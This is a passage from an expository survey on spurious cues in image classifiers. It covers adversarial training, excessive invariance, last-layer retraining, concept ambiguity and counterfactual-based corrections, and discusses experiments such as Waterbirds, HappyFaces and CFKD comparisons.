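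Moayeri and colleagues describe this as a game between the model and an attacker. If the model uses only core features, an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker uses the whole perturbation budget to change them, which leaves the cue intact and worth using. If the model used only the cue, the attacker would change the cue instead, so the best model uses both.

Moayeri and colleagues' own calculations with two core and three spurious features show the same pattern. The share of the model's squared weights on spurious features grew with the attacker's ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget. In further ℓ1 calculations, this share levelled off at the proportion of features that were spurious, because giving all features equal weight is the best defence against a strong ℓ1 attacker. With an ℓ∞ attacker, the model ignored the spurious features until the researchers increased the scale of those features.

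They then weakened the correlation between the core and spurious features. A model trained on all the features was consistently more vulnerable to this change than one trained only on the core features. The theory assumes that core and spurious features are separate inputs, which is plausible for a bird and its background but not for the bird's own colour. It also describes the weights that minimise the adversarial loss, and training on a limited set of examples may not find them.

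### Twenty adversarially trained networks

Moayeri and colleagues tested this prediction on 20 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. There was one ResNet-18 and one ResNet-50 for each of five ℓ2 budgets and five ℓ∞ budgets. Moayeri and colleagues compared each network with one of the same architecture trained without adversarial examples.

The Background Gap is the accuracy a network loses when an object moves from a matching background to a random one. On ImageNet-9, nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger gap than their ordinary counterparts. For the ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ2 budget, the gap was 18.9% of its accuracy on matching backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

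Adversarial training also makes networks less accurate, and Xiao and colleagues had found that less accurate networks tend to have larger gaps. The ordinary ResNet-50 classified 75.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly, while the one with the 18.9% drop classified only 56.1% correctly. Some of its larger gap may therefore reflect poorer object recognition. But the ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ∞ budget had a similar accuracy, 54.5%, and the networks trained with the other ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets also formed pairs with similar accuracy. Lower accuracy alone can't easily explain why larger gaps were much more common among the ℓ2 networks, although ten networks of each kind is a small sample.

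Moayeri and colleagues trained a new last layer on Waterbirds and kept the networks' other layers fixed. When the background did not match the bird, accuracy fell more for all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks than for the ordinary network of the same design. Because the last layer was trained without attacks, the experiment shows which features adversarial training on ImageNet had made easy to use. Adversarial training on Waterbirds itself might have a different effect.

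They also tested the networks on two sets of harder pictures. ImageNet-C adds blur, noise and other damage to both the object and the background of ImageNet pictures. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects taken in people's homes, with unusual backgrounds, angles and viewpoints. If adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds, it should do more harm on ObjectNet than on ImageNet-C. The ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to ordinary ImageNet accuracy was roughly the same for all the networks, but the ratio for ObjectNet was lower for the adversarially trained ones.

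Taking ratios is a reasonable way to allow for their lower accuracy. However, Moayeri and colleagues go too far in treating ObjectNet as a change to spurious features only. Turning a chair changes how the chair itself looks, and a detector that relies on the object may fail for that reason. The two background experiments are better evidence of reliance on backgrounds.

Another test added noise to either the object or the rest of the picture and compared how much accuracy fell. With ten broad classes, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ adversarial training made networks less sensitive to the object relative to its surroundings. With all thousand ImageNet classes, only ℓ2 training did. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the cues are smaller with a thousand classes, because a smaller change turns one class's typical background into another's. This explanation fits the theory, but they did not measure the size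 of the cues.

The results for wider ResNets varied more. The one trained with the largest ℓ2 budget had a background gap 50% larger than the ordinary network's, but some ℓ∞-trained networks had smaller gaps than the ordinary one. The linear model explains why ℓ∞ training might leave a cue unused, but Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain why ℓ∞ training would make a network rely on a cue less than ordinary training does.

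### A colour shift that protects the classifier

In these experiments, training against attacks increased reliance on cues. Moayeri and colleagues also tested whether adding a cue makes an ordinarily trained network harder to attack. They used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, numbered 0 to 9. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, they added 0.25 to the red values of most pictures in classes 0 to 4 and to the green values of most pictures in classes 5 to 9. The remaining pictures got the other colour. In the strongest version described, 95% of the pictures got the colour assigned to their class.

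A ResNet-18 learned to classify the pictures without adversarial training. The colours followed the same rule as often in testing as in training. The stronger the rule, the more accurate the network was, both with and without an attack. The difference in accuracy between the strongest and weakest rule was up to four times as large under attack as without one, depending on the attack.

The size of the cue explains much of this. To turn a red-shifted picture into a green-shifted one, an attacker has to change the red and green values of every pixel by 0.25, which is an ℓ2 change of about 11.3. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255, the largest used for the 20 networks, can undo only an eighth of the shift. The colour therefore still indicates which half of the classes contains the correct one while the attacker changes finer details.

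The way the classes were divided probably helped too. They are in alphabetical order, so cats and dogs fall in different halves, as do cars and trucks, and deer and horses. The colour therefore separates several of the pairs that a network would most easily confuse. A split that kept these pairs together might have given less protection.

Moayeri and colleagues found the same effect when they made half of the classes brighter and the other half darker. They also adapted the adversarially trained networks to ImageNet-9 pictures with either matching or random backgrounds, then tested them on pictures of the same kind. Every network was more accurate with matching backgrounds, and in nearly all cases the gain was larger under attack.

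In all three experiments, the test pictures preserved the link between cue and label, and the attacker could make only small changes. Recolouring the CIFAR-10 pictures would have made the network less accurate, because it relied on colour. Moayeri and colleagues note that the cues in their experiments may differ from the ones that others blame for adversarial vulnerability. Their results refute the general claim that relying on spurious cues makes a classifier easier to attack, but they don't rule out that relying on faint cues does.

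### Small attacks that reduce reliance on the cue

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports conditions under which adversarial perturbations make a classifier rely less on a cue. The study used artificial data with one core feature and one cue, both normally distributed around a positive or negative average. The sign of the core feature's average always follows the label, while the sign of the cue's average follows it in a fraction ζ of the examples.

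Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes whenever the classifier does, so Wang and colleagues simplified it to two stages. They calculated the best linear classifier for the original data, used it to perturb the data, and calculated the best classifier for the perturbed data. They then compared the two classifiers on data where the cue was right only half the time.

The perturbations reduced accuracy, as in Moayeri and colleagues' experiments, when the cue was strongly linked to the label and easier to separate into two classes than the core feature. But ℓ∞ perturbations improved accuracy when the link was moderate, or when it was strong but the core feature was easier to separate. The ℓ2 perturbations did not consistently improve accuracy. Trained classifiers showed similar patterns, including when the attack changed at every training step.

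A rough calculation suggests why the norm matters. The ℓ∞ attack moves both features by the full budget of 0.01, even if the classifier gives the cue very little weight. Suppose both features have averages of ±1 and the cue is right 60% of the time. Before the attack, the core feature's average agreement with the label is 1 and the cue's is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The attack lowers them to 0.99 and 0.19. The core feature loses 1% of its agreement and the cue loses 5%, so a classifier trained on the perturbed data should rely less on the cue. An ℓ2 attack moves features in proportion to their weights, so it would barely move a cue with a small weight.

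If the cue is right 95% of the time, its average agreement is 0.9 and the attack reduces it by 1.1%, almost the same proportion as for the core feature. Which feature loses proportionally more then depends mainly on their sizes. With averages of ±3, the cue would lose only about 0.4%. This agrees with Moayeri and colleagues' finding that ℓ∞ training favours a cue when the cue is large. It might also help explain why the wider ResNets relied less on backgrounds after ℓ∞ training, but that is speculative because Wang and colleagues tested only linear classifiers on two artificial features. Their calculations also used an attack budget of 0.01 with averages between 0.5 and 3, so the attack moved a feature by at most 2% of its average.

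### Simpler networks under different attacks

Shah and colleagues linked simplicity bias to adversarial vulnerability, mainly in artificial data. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) tested the link in CLIP models that they trained further on CIFAR-10. They strengthened the bias by making the networks' activation functions smoother, not by adding a known cue. This made the networks less sensitive to fine detail but left them still sensitive to gradual changes across a picture.

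The table shows accuracy under two attacks. PGD follows the gradient and was limited to an ℓ∞ change of 0.03. Pixle rearranges pixels and uses only the network's scores.

| Smoothing | ResNet-50, PGD | ResNet-50, Pixle | ResNet-101, PGD | ResNet-101, Pixle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 15.6% | 33.9% | 17.9% |
| Slight | 40.7% | 17.8% | 35.5% | 15.2% |
| Moderate | 28.1% | 12.8% | 22.4% | 18.1% |
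| Strong | 26.6% | 3.6% | 22.7% | 12.2% |

Stronger simplicity bias mostly reduced accuracy under PGD and three other gradient-based attacks, as Shah and colleagues would predict. Under Pixle, the ResNet-50 did best with slight smoothing and the ResNet-101 with moderate smoothing. Chang and colleagues used another method to vary the simplicity bias of a vision transformer. As the bias grew, the transformer's accuracy fell under PGD but stayed between 90.6% and 92.6% under Pixle.

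The gradient-based results may exaggerate how much closer the pictures came to a flip. Smoother activation functions can make the gradient a better guide for the attacker, so the search may find flips it would have missed in the original network. Another gradient-based attack, BIM, left the unsmoothed ResNet-50 with 88.3% accuracy, compared with 41.2% under the very similar PGD, so at least one of the attacks must have missed many possible flips.

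The smoother networks did better on new photographs. Strong smoothing raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 90.2% to 92.3% on CIFAR-10.1, a later test set with the same classes. CIFAR-10.1 does not deliberately break any particular correlation, so this result does not show that the networks would withstand a change to a spurious cue.

### Norm, cue size and the changes an attacker may make

Shah and colleagues compared a network that relies on one simple feature with a classifier that averages many features. In their theory, Moayeri and colleagues compare using only the core features with adding a cue to them. The two results can both hold because the comparisons are different. In the earlier bird example with 17 features, a classifier that uses only the cue is much easier to attack under ℓ2 than one that uses only the parts of the bird, while a classifier that uses both is slightly harder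 to attack.

Under ℓ∞, neither effect appears when the features are the same size, but a larger cue changes this. That may explain Shah and colleagues' results on pictures of digits stacked on photographs, where adversarially trained networks withstood nearly all attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Black-and-white digits are a very large cue by this measure, because turning a zero into a one means changing some pixels from black to white. A network could therefore withstand the attack by using only the digit, but it would still change its answer if a person swapped the zero for a one.

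Whether a feature is robust under Ilyas and colleagues' definition depends on which changes the attacker may make. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a colour that is right 95% of the time has a usefulness of 0.9, and its robust usefulness is barely lower if the attacker may make only small changes to the pixels. If the attacker may also recolour the picture, they can always make the colour point to the wrong half of the classes, and its robust usefulness falls to −1. Adversarial training would strongly penalise reliance on the cue, but only if someone had thought to include recolouring among the allowed changes.

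## What a flip shows about the concept a network has learned

A network that calls a mallard a waterbird on a lake and a landbird in a forest may have learned nothing about birds. It may instead have learned a lot about birds but given the background more weight, or it may have learned a consistent rule about backgrounds that fitted the training labels. The flip alone does not show which, because it would occur in all three cases.

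A detector has a stable concept of an object if it passes two tests. In the cue test, the experimenter changes only the cue, and the output has to stay the same. In the object test, the experimenter keeps the cue but replaces the object with one from another class, and the output has to change. Most of the edits described so far were cue tests, which even a program that answers "waterbird" to every picture would pass.

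The table shows how four detectors respond to edits of a picture of a waterbird on water.

| | Output changes when a landbird replaces the waterbird | Output stays the same when a landbird replaces the waterbird |
|---|---|---|
| **Output stays the same when land replaces the water** | Follows the bird: passes both tests | Needs a waterbird or water: fails the object test |
| **Output changes when land replaces the water** | Needs a waterbird and water: fails the cue test | Follows the background: fails both tests |

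A detector for "waterbird or water" and a detector for "waterbird and water" can have the same weights and differ only in the constant added to the score. Suppose a waterbird and a water background each add 1, and a landbird and a land background each subtract 1. With a constant of +1, the score is positive if either the waterbird or the water is present. With a constant of −1, the score is positive only if both are present.

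The result also depends on the starting picture. Given a picture of a landbird on land, the "or" detector passes the object test but fails the cue test, because adding water alone flips its output. An experimenter therefore has to start from pictures of every class. Turning an object upside down belongs to neither test, because it changes the object's appearance but not its class.

### Too sensitive and too invariant

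Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define the two failures by comparing a classifier with an oracle, an ideal judge such as a careful person. D(x) is the classifier's label for a picture x, o(x) is the oracle's label, and x* is the changed picture:

too sensitive: D(x*) ≠ D(x), although o(x*) = o(x)

too invariant: D(x*) = D(x), although o(x*) ≠ o(x).

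The same picture can be evidence of either failure, depending on which picture it is compared with. For example, a classifier might label a landbird on water "waterbird". If it correctly labelled the same bird on land, then changing only the background changed the label. If the comparison is a waterbird on the same water, also labelled "waterbird", then the classifier gave two different kinds of bird the same label.

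To look for excessive invariance, Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network. It turns the numbers that make up a picture into equally many new numbers without losing information, so it can also run backwards. On ImageNet, a thousand of the new numbers are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. The researchers combined the scores of a picture A with the ignored numbers of a picture B and ran the network backwards. The result looked like B, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as A for all thousand classes. The network classified ImageNet pictures about as well as a ResNet-18, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. A gradient search produced similar pictures for a ResNet-152, with nearly identical scores.

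These pictures show that the scores leave out much of what a person uses to tell the classes apart. They are less convincing as evidence that invariance is a separate problem, because the new picture looks like B and could equally be called a version of B whose label changed for no visible reason, which is excessive sensitivity. Constructed pictures also do not show how often ordinary photographs cause such errors.

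A planted cue gives clearer evidence. Jacobsen and colleagues added a single pixel to the left edge of pictures of handwritten digits, in a position that identified the digit. A ResNet made no errors on the training pictures, but its error rate was 73.8% when the researchers removed the pixel and left the digits unchanged. Random guessing would give an error rate of 90%. In another version, each digit had its own type of background texture, and the error rate was 87.8% after the researchers shuffled the textures.

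They trace the problem to cross-entropy, the usual training loss. In an invertible network, the information that a picture x contains about its label y has two parts:

I(y; x) = I(y; scores) + I(y; ignored numbers, given the scores).

Ordinary training increases only the information about the label in the scores. If one pixel gives away the digit, the scores can contain all of that information without using the digit's shape. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier to read the label from the ignored numbers, and trained the network to make that classifier fail. This forces information about the shape into the scores.

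Training an invertible network with the new loss lowered the error rate after removal of the pixel to 34.7%. The paper reports an improvement of up to 38 points, but the baseline for that figure is a ResNet with ordinary training. Within the invertible network, the new loss reduced the error rate by 22 points for the pixel and 14 for the textures. Even if the method works perfectly, the network can still make errors, because the theorem guarantees, under certain assumptions, that the scores still contain the information about the class after the cue changes, but not that the correct class has the highest score.

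Training a network to withstand small perturbations can make excessive invariance worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to withstand changes within a size limit were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that altered the true label but not the classifier's output. The attacks could find such changes within that limit.

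Among Fawzi and colleagues' pale sports balls, for example, an ℓ∞ change of 0.11 is enough to turn a basketball into a football, so a classifier that keeps its label under every such change must give both the same label. Tramèr and colleagues call such conflicts fundamental in the title of *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). The conflict arises when training treats every change below a certain size as harmless, but some of those changes alter the object. The cue test and the object test are still compatible, since a detector that follows the bird passes both.

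### Never learned

The simplest explanation of a flip is that the network has learned nothing about the object. Shah and colleagues' networks seem to be a clear example, since they ignored the photographs stacked below the digits.

Kirichenko and colleagues examined what such networks had learned internally. They used similar stacked pictures, with zeros and ones above sevens and nines, coats and dresses, or cars and trucks. The top half was the cue, and the bottom half always determined the correct label. When the cue matched the label in every training picture, the networks had 0% accuracy on the worst group because they followed the cue whenever the halves disagreed.

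The researchers then trained a new linear classifier on the activations of the last convolutional layer, using pictures in which the halves were unrelated. It identified the sevens and nines and the coats and dresses accurately, but was much less accurate on the cars and trucks, the hardest of the three pairs. The explanation that the network never learned the object is therefore most plausible when the cue has no exceptions and the object is far more complex than the cue. When only 1% of the network's original training pictures were exceptions, the new classifier came close to the best achievable accuracy on all three pairs.

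A network can also get every exception in its training set right without learning the object. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained a ResNet-18 to tell whether a small red square was dark or bright. The brightness of the background matched the class in 98% of the 800 training pictures, leaving eight exceptions in each class. The network memorised the exceptions and classified all 800 pictures correctly, but on new pictures its accuracy on the worst group was 1.8%.

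Because the only relevant properties of these pictures are the brightness of the square and the brightness of the background, Delzer and Bender could plot the network's output for every combination of the two. The network's decision depended almost entirely on the background, though earlier layers may still have encoded the square's brightness.

### Learned but outvoted

A network may also recognise the object and still give the wrong label because the cue carries more weight. In the earlier invented example, a mallard contributed +2 to the score and a forest −3. The network had learned something about mallards, in the sense that replacing the mallard with a landbird would have lowered the score further.

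Waterbirds provides the best evidence for this explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the version without exceptions, and it got only 38.4% on its worst group. The same network scored 94% on birds against plain grey, almost as much as a network trained only on such pictures, so it must have had features that distinguish the birds.

If the features are there and only their weights are wrong, changing the weights should be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues call their method deep feature reweighting. It works as follows:

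1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the full, skewed training set.
2. Discard its last layer, which combines the features into class scores, and freeze all the others.
3. Collect a small set of pictures in which every combination of class and cue is equally common. These should not come from the original training set.
4. Train a new last layer on this set, with a penalty that encourages it to drop irrelevant features. Repeat with ten balanced samples and average the weights.

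On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Group DRO, a method that trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups it gets wrong, reached 91.4%. Mean accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the skewed training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On the CelebA hair-colour task, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

The Waterbirds networks had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of birds, so they may have learned the bird features there. Retraining the last layer shows that the features were available, but not that the networks learned them from Waterbirds. The stacked pictures are better evidence on this point because those networks had no earlier training.

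The last layer is not always the only reason a network follows the cue. Networks trained on ImageNet often classify by texture, such as the pattern of an animal's coat, when texture and shape conflict. A ResNet-50 followed shape in 21.4% of such pictures. Retraining only its last layer on pictures without useful textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on them gave 81.4%. Texture had outweighed some of the information about shape, but the frozen layers probably did not represent shape well enough for a new last layer to rely on it more.

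### Another concept that fits the labels

In the two previous explanations, the network has failed to learn or use the intended concept. But the labels may not have determined which concept was intended. If two rules fit every training example, a network that learns either one has done what training required.

The standard illustration is a story about the American military, which supposedly trained a network in the 1980s to find tanks hidden among trees. The network classified held-out photographs perfectly but failed on new ones, because the original photographs with tanks had all been taken in one kind of weather and those without tanks in another. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman call the story apocryphal in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*. In their summary, the tanks were photographed in sunshine, but in the 1998 version they quote, the tanks were photographed under cloudy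 skies.

Leask and colleagues recreated the tank story by fine-tuning a CLIP model on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. The model perfectly separated the 30 training pictures they show. They then tested it on similar pictures in which brightness and tanks were less closely linked. Of 30 random examples, the 15 it ranked as most tank-like included more pictures without tanks than with them. The model had learned to detect brightness. They give no accuracy figures or technical details of their method, so the result shows that the story could happen but not how often it does.

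Classifying by brightness seems an obvious mistake only because everyone knows what a tank detector is for. Aligned AI, the company that published the tank experiment, also made a data set called HappyFaces, in which every training picture shows a face with a word written across it. Smiling faces have the word "HAPPY" and the others have "SAD". A classifier might learn to recognise expressions or to read the words, and neither rule is obviously wrong.

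A classifier that answers "sad" when shown a smiling face with the word "SAD" has followed a spurious cue if its purpose is to recognise emotions. If its purpose is to read text, the answer is correct and the smile is the spurious cue. A classifier that reads the word may have a stable concept of it, because its output changes when the word changes but not when the expression changes. A flip after someone edits the word would then be evidence that the concept is stable.

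With few examples, a rule can also fit by accident. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider a feature that is present in half of all pictures, whatever their class. The chance that it takes the same value in all n examples of a class is

2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 2^(1−n).

If an unrelated feature is equally likely to be present or absent in each example, the chance that it is the same in all eight examples of a class is 1 in 128. About eight out of 1,000 such features would therefore look perfectly consistent within the class. Examples of the other class can rule out most of them, but not a mark that rarely appears in that class, such as a copyright tag.

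### Asking about the pictures that divide the hypotheses

More examples in which the face and the word agree cannot show whether "happy" meant the face or the word. Aligned AI proposes that the learner produce one classifier for the expression and one for the word, then ask a person about a picture on which they disagree. If the person says that a smiling face with the word "SAD" is happy, the expression classifier is the intended one, and this also determines the label of every other picture in which the face and the word conflict.

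Producing the second classifier requires pictures outside the training pattern, but they do not need labels. A reader's comment on the HappyFaces post describes a simple method in which a program sorts the unlabelled pictures into four clusters by similarity. Two clusters match the labelled pictures, which show smiling faces with "HAPPY" and unsmiling faces with "SAD". The other two contain the conflicting pictures, smiling faces with "SAD" and unsmiling faces with "HAPPY". Either of these two clusters can be assigned to "happy" and the other to "sad", and both choices give a classifier that fits all the labels.

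Choosing a picture on which the classifiers disagree also saves effort. If one unlabelled picture in ten contains a conflict, a person labelling at random will need ten on average to reach one that settles the question. A person who can run both classifiers can find such a picture first and label only that one, provided the label is reliable. In the tank experiment, the two pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most were enough to show that one classifier followed brightness and the other tanks. With more hypotheses, each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number remaining, so choosing among eight takes at least three answers.

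Finding the right hypotheses is difficult when conflicts are rare. On HappyFaces, Aligned AI reports a score of 0.925 with conflicts in 10% of the unlabelled pictures, and an average of 0.903 over all rates from 0% to 30%. The company notes that mostly random behaviour can reach 0.75, so these scores are less impressive than they look. For example, a method that returned the word reader twice would be right about every word and half of the expressions, averaging 75%. Aligned AI had not published its method when it announced these results. DivDis, an earlier method for finding several classifiers that fit the same labels, works best when about half of the pictures contain conflicts.

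A person's answers can only be used to choose among the hypotheses the program proposes. If those are "smile" and "word" but the intended concept was "visible teeth", the answers may fit "smile" better without anyone noticing the difference.

### True and false counterfactuals

Researchers can use a program to make a picture that reveals what a classifier relies on, instead of searching for one. A counterfactual explanation is a version of a picture with a small but meaningful change that flips the classifier's output. The change should be visible, unlike the faint noise of many adversarial perturbations, and the result should look like a real picture.

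Delzer and Bender give the example of a classifier that sorts photographs of faces into "smiling" and "not smiling". Each photograph has a watermark, which is usually bolder on the smiling faces. One counterfactual for an unsmiling face changes the mouth into a smile. This is a true counterfactual, because the change that flipped the output also changed the correct label. Another changes only the watermark, making it bolder. This is a false counterfactual, because the person is still not smiling.

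A false counterfactual is therefore a failed cue test that a program found without being given the cue in advance. A true counterfactual shows that the output responds to the object, but not that it ignores the cue, because the same classifier may produce both kinds. To find several counterfactuals, the software that Delzer and Bender used blocks each direction of change once it has flipped the output, so the next attempt has to change something else. A generative model keeps the results realistic.

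Counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD, uses these pictures to correct the classifier. A teacher, ideally a human expert, gives each counterfactual its correct label. The method then adds the false counterfactuals to the training data with these labels and trains the classifier further. An unsmiling face with a bold watermark, labelled "not smiling", is an exception that the original data lacked, so CFKD can work even when the cue predicted every training label. The share of true counterfactuals also measures progress, since it approaches 1 as the classifier's predictions come to match the teacher's labels.

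### Which corrections held up

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other methods on nine small data sets. Eight of them covered four tasks: the squares, the watermarked faces, blond hair with gender as the cue, and possible breast cancer in microscope pictures from two hospitals whose pictures differed in colour. Each task had one version with two rare groups and another with only one. The ninth data set contained microscope pictures of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, with follicle size as the cue.

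The measure was accuracy averaged equally over the four combinations of class and cue. The table gives the average gain over the uncorrected networks, calculated from the published results. The methods that need cue labels received the true ones.

| Method | How it corrects the network | Average gain, in points | Data sets improved | Best method on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | Adjusts only the last layer, using equal groups | 4.2 | 8 of 9 | 1 |
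| Group DRO | Adjusts all layers, with more weight on groups with high loss | 6.6 | 9 of 9 | 0 |
| P-ClArC | Removes from the activations a direction associated with the cue | 10.6 | 9 of 9 | 0 |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises the network if its scores change along that direction | 14.3 | 8 of 9 | 2 |
| CFKD | Adds false counterfactuals with their correct labels | 19.4 | 8 of 9 | 6 |

CFKD performed best. On the squares with two rare groups, it raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 88.3%. It failed on one version of the cancer pictures, where average group accuracy stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause. The counterfactuals looked plausible to them, but judging whether a change to the tissue makes it cancerous takes medical expertise.

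The comparison probably makes CFKD look somewhat better than it is. Its teacher was a network trained on a balanced version of the data, not a human expert, so CFKD had information the other methods lacked. Bender also co-invented CFKD, so a test by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence.

Last-layer retraining did far worse than in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, but under much harder conditions. On eight of the data sets it used only eight pictures per group, all from the original training set. The networks had usually memorised these pictures already, so the loss was close to zero and retraining hardly changed the weights. On the follicles, with 93 pictures per group, it raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, second only to CFKD. Its failure on the squares is therefore weak evidence that the network had never learned the object.

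RR-ClArC had the second-largest gains but was less dependable. Its results varied greatly with its settings, which the researchers had to choose using validation sets with only two pictures in each rare group. A classifier that guesses gets both right a quarter of the time. RR-ClArC also needs labels for the cue, which CFKD does not. When software estimated those labels, RR-ClArC's average group accuracy on one set of watermarked faces fell from 68.7% to 57.0%.

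### Telling the explanations apart

Removing the cue can show whether a network never learned to recognise the objects or learned to but gave the cue more weight. If the network then classifies the objects correctly, it must have features for them, as with the birds on grey. If it fails, the result is harder to interpret, because the edited picture may still contain a cue. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a black space above a car looks more like the digit one than a zero, since a one has fewer white pixels.

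The object test can help even when the label does not flip, if the experimenter records the score. In the invented example, a mallard in a forest scores −1. If a landbird contributes −2, replacing the mallard with one lowers the score to −5. The label is "landbird" both times, but the 4-point drop shows that the network responds to the bird. If the score stayed at −1 for many such pairs, the output would not depend on the bird.

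Retraining only the last layer can show whether the frozen layers contain features that the output ignores. A failure is evidence that the features are missing only if the new layer was trained on enough new pictures. Because even an untrained network passes on some information about a picture, a success has to be compared with a control. For Waterbirds, the natural control is the same network after pretraining on ImageNet but before training on Waterbirds. If a new last layer worked equally well on that network, the bird features would have come from ImageNet.

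None of these measurements can show that the network learned a different concept because the labels allowed it. That requires looking at the training data. In HappyFaces, no label contradicts the word rule, so nothing inside the network can reveal which rule was intended. In the usual version of Waterbirds, 240 pictures contradict the background rule, so the labels favour the bird, and the network's reliance on the background must come from how it learned. When naming the intended feature in the prompt changes how much a classifier built on a language model relies on the spurious cue, as it did in most of the text experiments, ambiguity was probably part of the problem.

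The explanations can also be true at the same time. In the version of Waterbirds where the type of bird always matches the background, a network could predict the labels from either one, and the background often affected the final score more than the bird did.

### Cues that nobody tested

A detector that passes every available cue test may still rely on a cue nobody has thought of. Delzer and Bender found two such cues by accident while using software that groups pictures by which parts influenced the classifier. They expected it to separate the pictures in the cancer dataset by hospital, but it instead picked out a few with a black bar across part of the image. In their sample, the bar appeared only in pictures of healthy tissue. The software also often grouped the photographs of blond and dark-haired people by background colour instead of gender. The study had not set out to test either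 cue, and it had no labels with which to measure their effect.

Correcting a known cue does not remove this risk, and it can make other cues more harmful, as happened with the city and country cars. False counterfactuals can reveal unknown cues, but only those that the software can change and the teacher recognises as irrelevant.

Passing the object test as well is better evidence, but replacing an object changes many things. When an experimenter pastes a sparrow over a mallard, the bill and feet change, but so do the size, colour, sharpness and lighting. If most of the waterbirds in a collection were photographed from a distance, a detector could rely on their blurred feathers. It would keep its label when the background changed and change it when a sharp sparrow replaced a blurred mallard, so it would pass both tests without using any core feature. Sharpening the mallard would reveal this,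 but only an experimenter who already suspected blur would think to try it.
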